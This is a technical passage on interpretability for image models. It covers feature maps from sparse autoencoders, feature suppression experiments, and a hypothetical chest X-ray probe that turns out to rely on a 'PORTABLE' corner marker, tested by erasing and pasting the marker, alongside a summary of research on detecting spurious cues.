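Each column is a map, and together they add up to the ordinary map. The head is bright mainly because of "red", and a fifth of the value that the features explain comes from "foliage". The names are guesses based on images with high activations. The "red" feature might respond to any saturated colour, and recolouring the cap would show whether it does.

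The remainder belongs in the figure too. If an autoencoder leaves only 4% of a token's squared length unexplained, the error for a token of length 50 still has length 10. If that error points along a $w$ of length 1, it adds 10 to the product, more than all the features in the example.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combined such features with maps and interventions, mostly on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten ImageNet classes. The maps, called Grad-FAM, apply the idea of Grad-CAM to a feature's activation instead of a class score. For a photograph of a golf ball, the strongest feature covered the whole ball, another covered its surface texture, and two more covered parts of the club. Suppressing the feature for "church" cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes.

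That result is not very informative, because a feature that is active for only one class adds little to the class label. It doesn't show whether the network uses steeples or windows. A "tower" feature was more useful, because both churches and old petrol pumps activated it. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, so the network evidently had other evidence for churches. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that the network had used towers as evidence against chain saws.

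Flovik's edit shrinks the classifier's weights on every coordinate that the feature uses, so it may also affect other features that use the same coordinates. Removing the feature's direction would be more selective. Flovik repeated the main steps on a ViT-B/16, with the autoencoder on the final class token. The maps then have to come from an earlier layer, as with any class-token probe.

### A chest X-ray probe and a corner marker

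In a hypothetical case that combines these tests, a hospital trains a linear probe for pneumonia on the averaged patch tokens of a frozen encoder. One X-ray gets a logit of 2.4. The brightest tokens, which contribute 1.1 to it, lie over the word "PORTABLE", which staff add in an upper corner when they take the image at the bedside. The probe may be responding to the marker, but other explanations also fit the map. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the corner tokens' contribution when someone edits the image and reruns the encoder.

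| Why the corner is bright | Erase the marker | Add it to an unmarked image | Mask the lungs | Match the contrast to other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the marker | Falls | Rises | Same | Same |
| Attention stored information about the lungs there | Same | Same | Falls | Same |
| The tokens hold the image's overall contrast, which differs for portable machines | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
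| The corner adds the same amount to every image | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The hospital erases the marker from 200 marked pneumonia images by filling the area with the surrounding background. The corner's average contribution falls from 1.1 to 0.1, and the average logit falls from 2.4 to 0.8. Erasing an equally large area in the opposite corner lowers the logit by 0.05. Masking the lungs and matching the contrast leave the corner's contribution almost unchanged. So the probe uses the marker. The logit falls by more than the corner's contribution does because attention had also spread information about the marker to other tokens.

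Next, the staff paste the marker onto 200 unmarked images that the probe had correctly classed as healthy. The probe now classes 124 of them as pneumonia, a share of 0.62. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues call this share the spurious score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In their experiments, they treated a model as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1, so this probe relies on the marker heavily but not exclusively.

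These results don't identify the feature. A white block of the same size changes the diagnosis in 3% of the images, a single letter "L" in 5%, and the scrambled letters of "PORTABLE" in 58%. The probe therefore responds to a line of lettering and hardly depends on which word it spells. A patient's name printed in the corner might have the same effect.

Direction removal gives a similar result. The staff compute the average difference between the pooled features of the same images with and without the pasted marker, then set the component along this direction to its average for unmarked images. The logit of the marked pneumonia images falls by 1.5, close to the 1.6 from erasing the marker, so this one direction accounts for most of the marker's effect on the logit. These results do not show that the encoder uses lettering in its own computation.

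The probe learned the cue because 68% of the pneumonia images in the training data have the marker, compared with 14% of the others. Checking these rates also matters because a suppressor variable could pass the erasing and pasting tests without being associated with the disease. The hospital can now erase the markers from all training images, train a new probe and repeat the pasting test. It should also compare the two probes on pneumonia patients without a marker. Bedside images differ in other ways, such as the patient's posture, and the new probe may rely on one of those instead.

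### Cues that nobody suspects

The hospital was lucky to look at an image with a marker on it. Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the images examined have no marker. They trained convolutional networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then drew maps with four gradient-based methods and compared them by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps.

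When an image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps resembled the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. Similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across methods and datasets. For images without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that anything was wrong with the network. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

False alarms were also common. When networks did not rely on the tag, their maps of tagged images still had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal map for a network that did. A gradient map can highlight a conspicuous object in a corner whether or not the score depends on it, so anyone who finds a bright marker should run an erasing test before reporting a shortcut.

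Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for a classifier that relied on an artificial cue.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient map averaged over noisy copies of the image | 3 | 3 |
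| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and only when given a warning. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a direction for a concept that the user has named, so it tests a feature, whereas a heatmap shows a location. However, somebody has to think of the concept first.

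*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. But a measurable difference between explanations doesn't guarantee that a person looking at one heatmap would notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test class activation maps or vision transformers, so their similarity values don't carry over to a probe on a frozen encoder. The difficulty with unmarked images still applies, because no map can highlight a marker that isn't in the picture. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding a misleading cue by choosing images from every hospital, machine and marker type in the data. These should include the highest-scoring images of patients without the disease, where a cue that raises the score on its own is most likely to appear.
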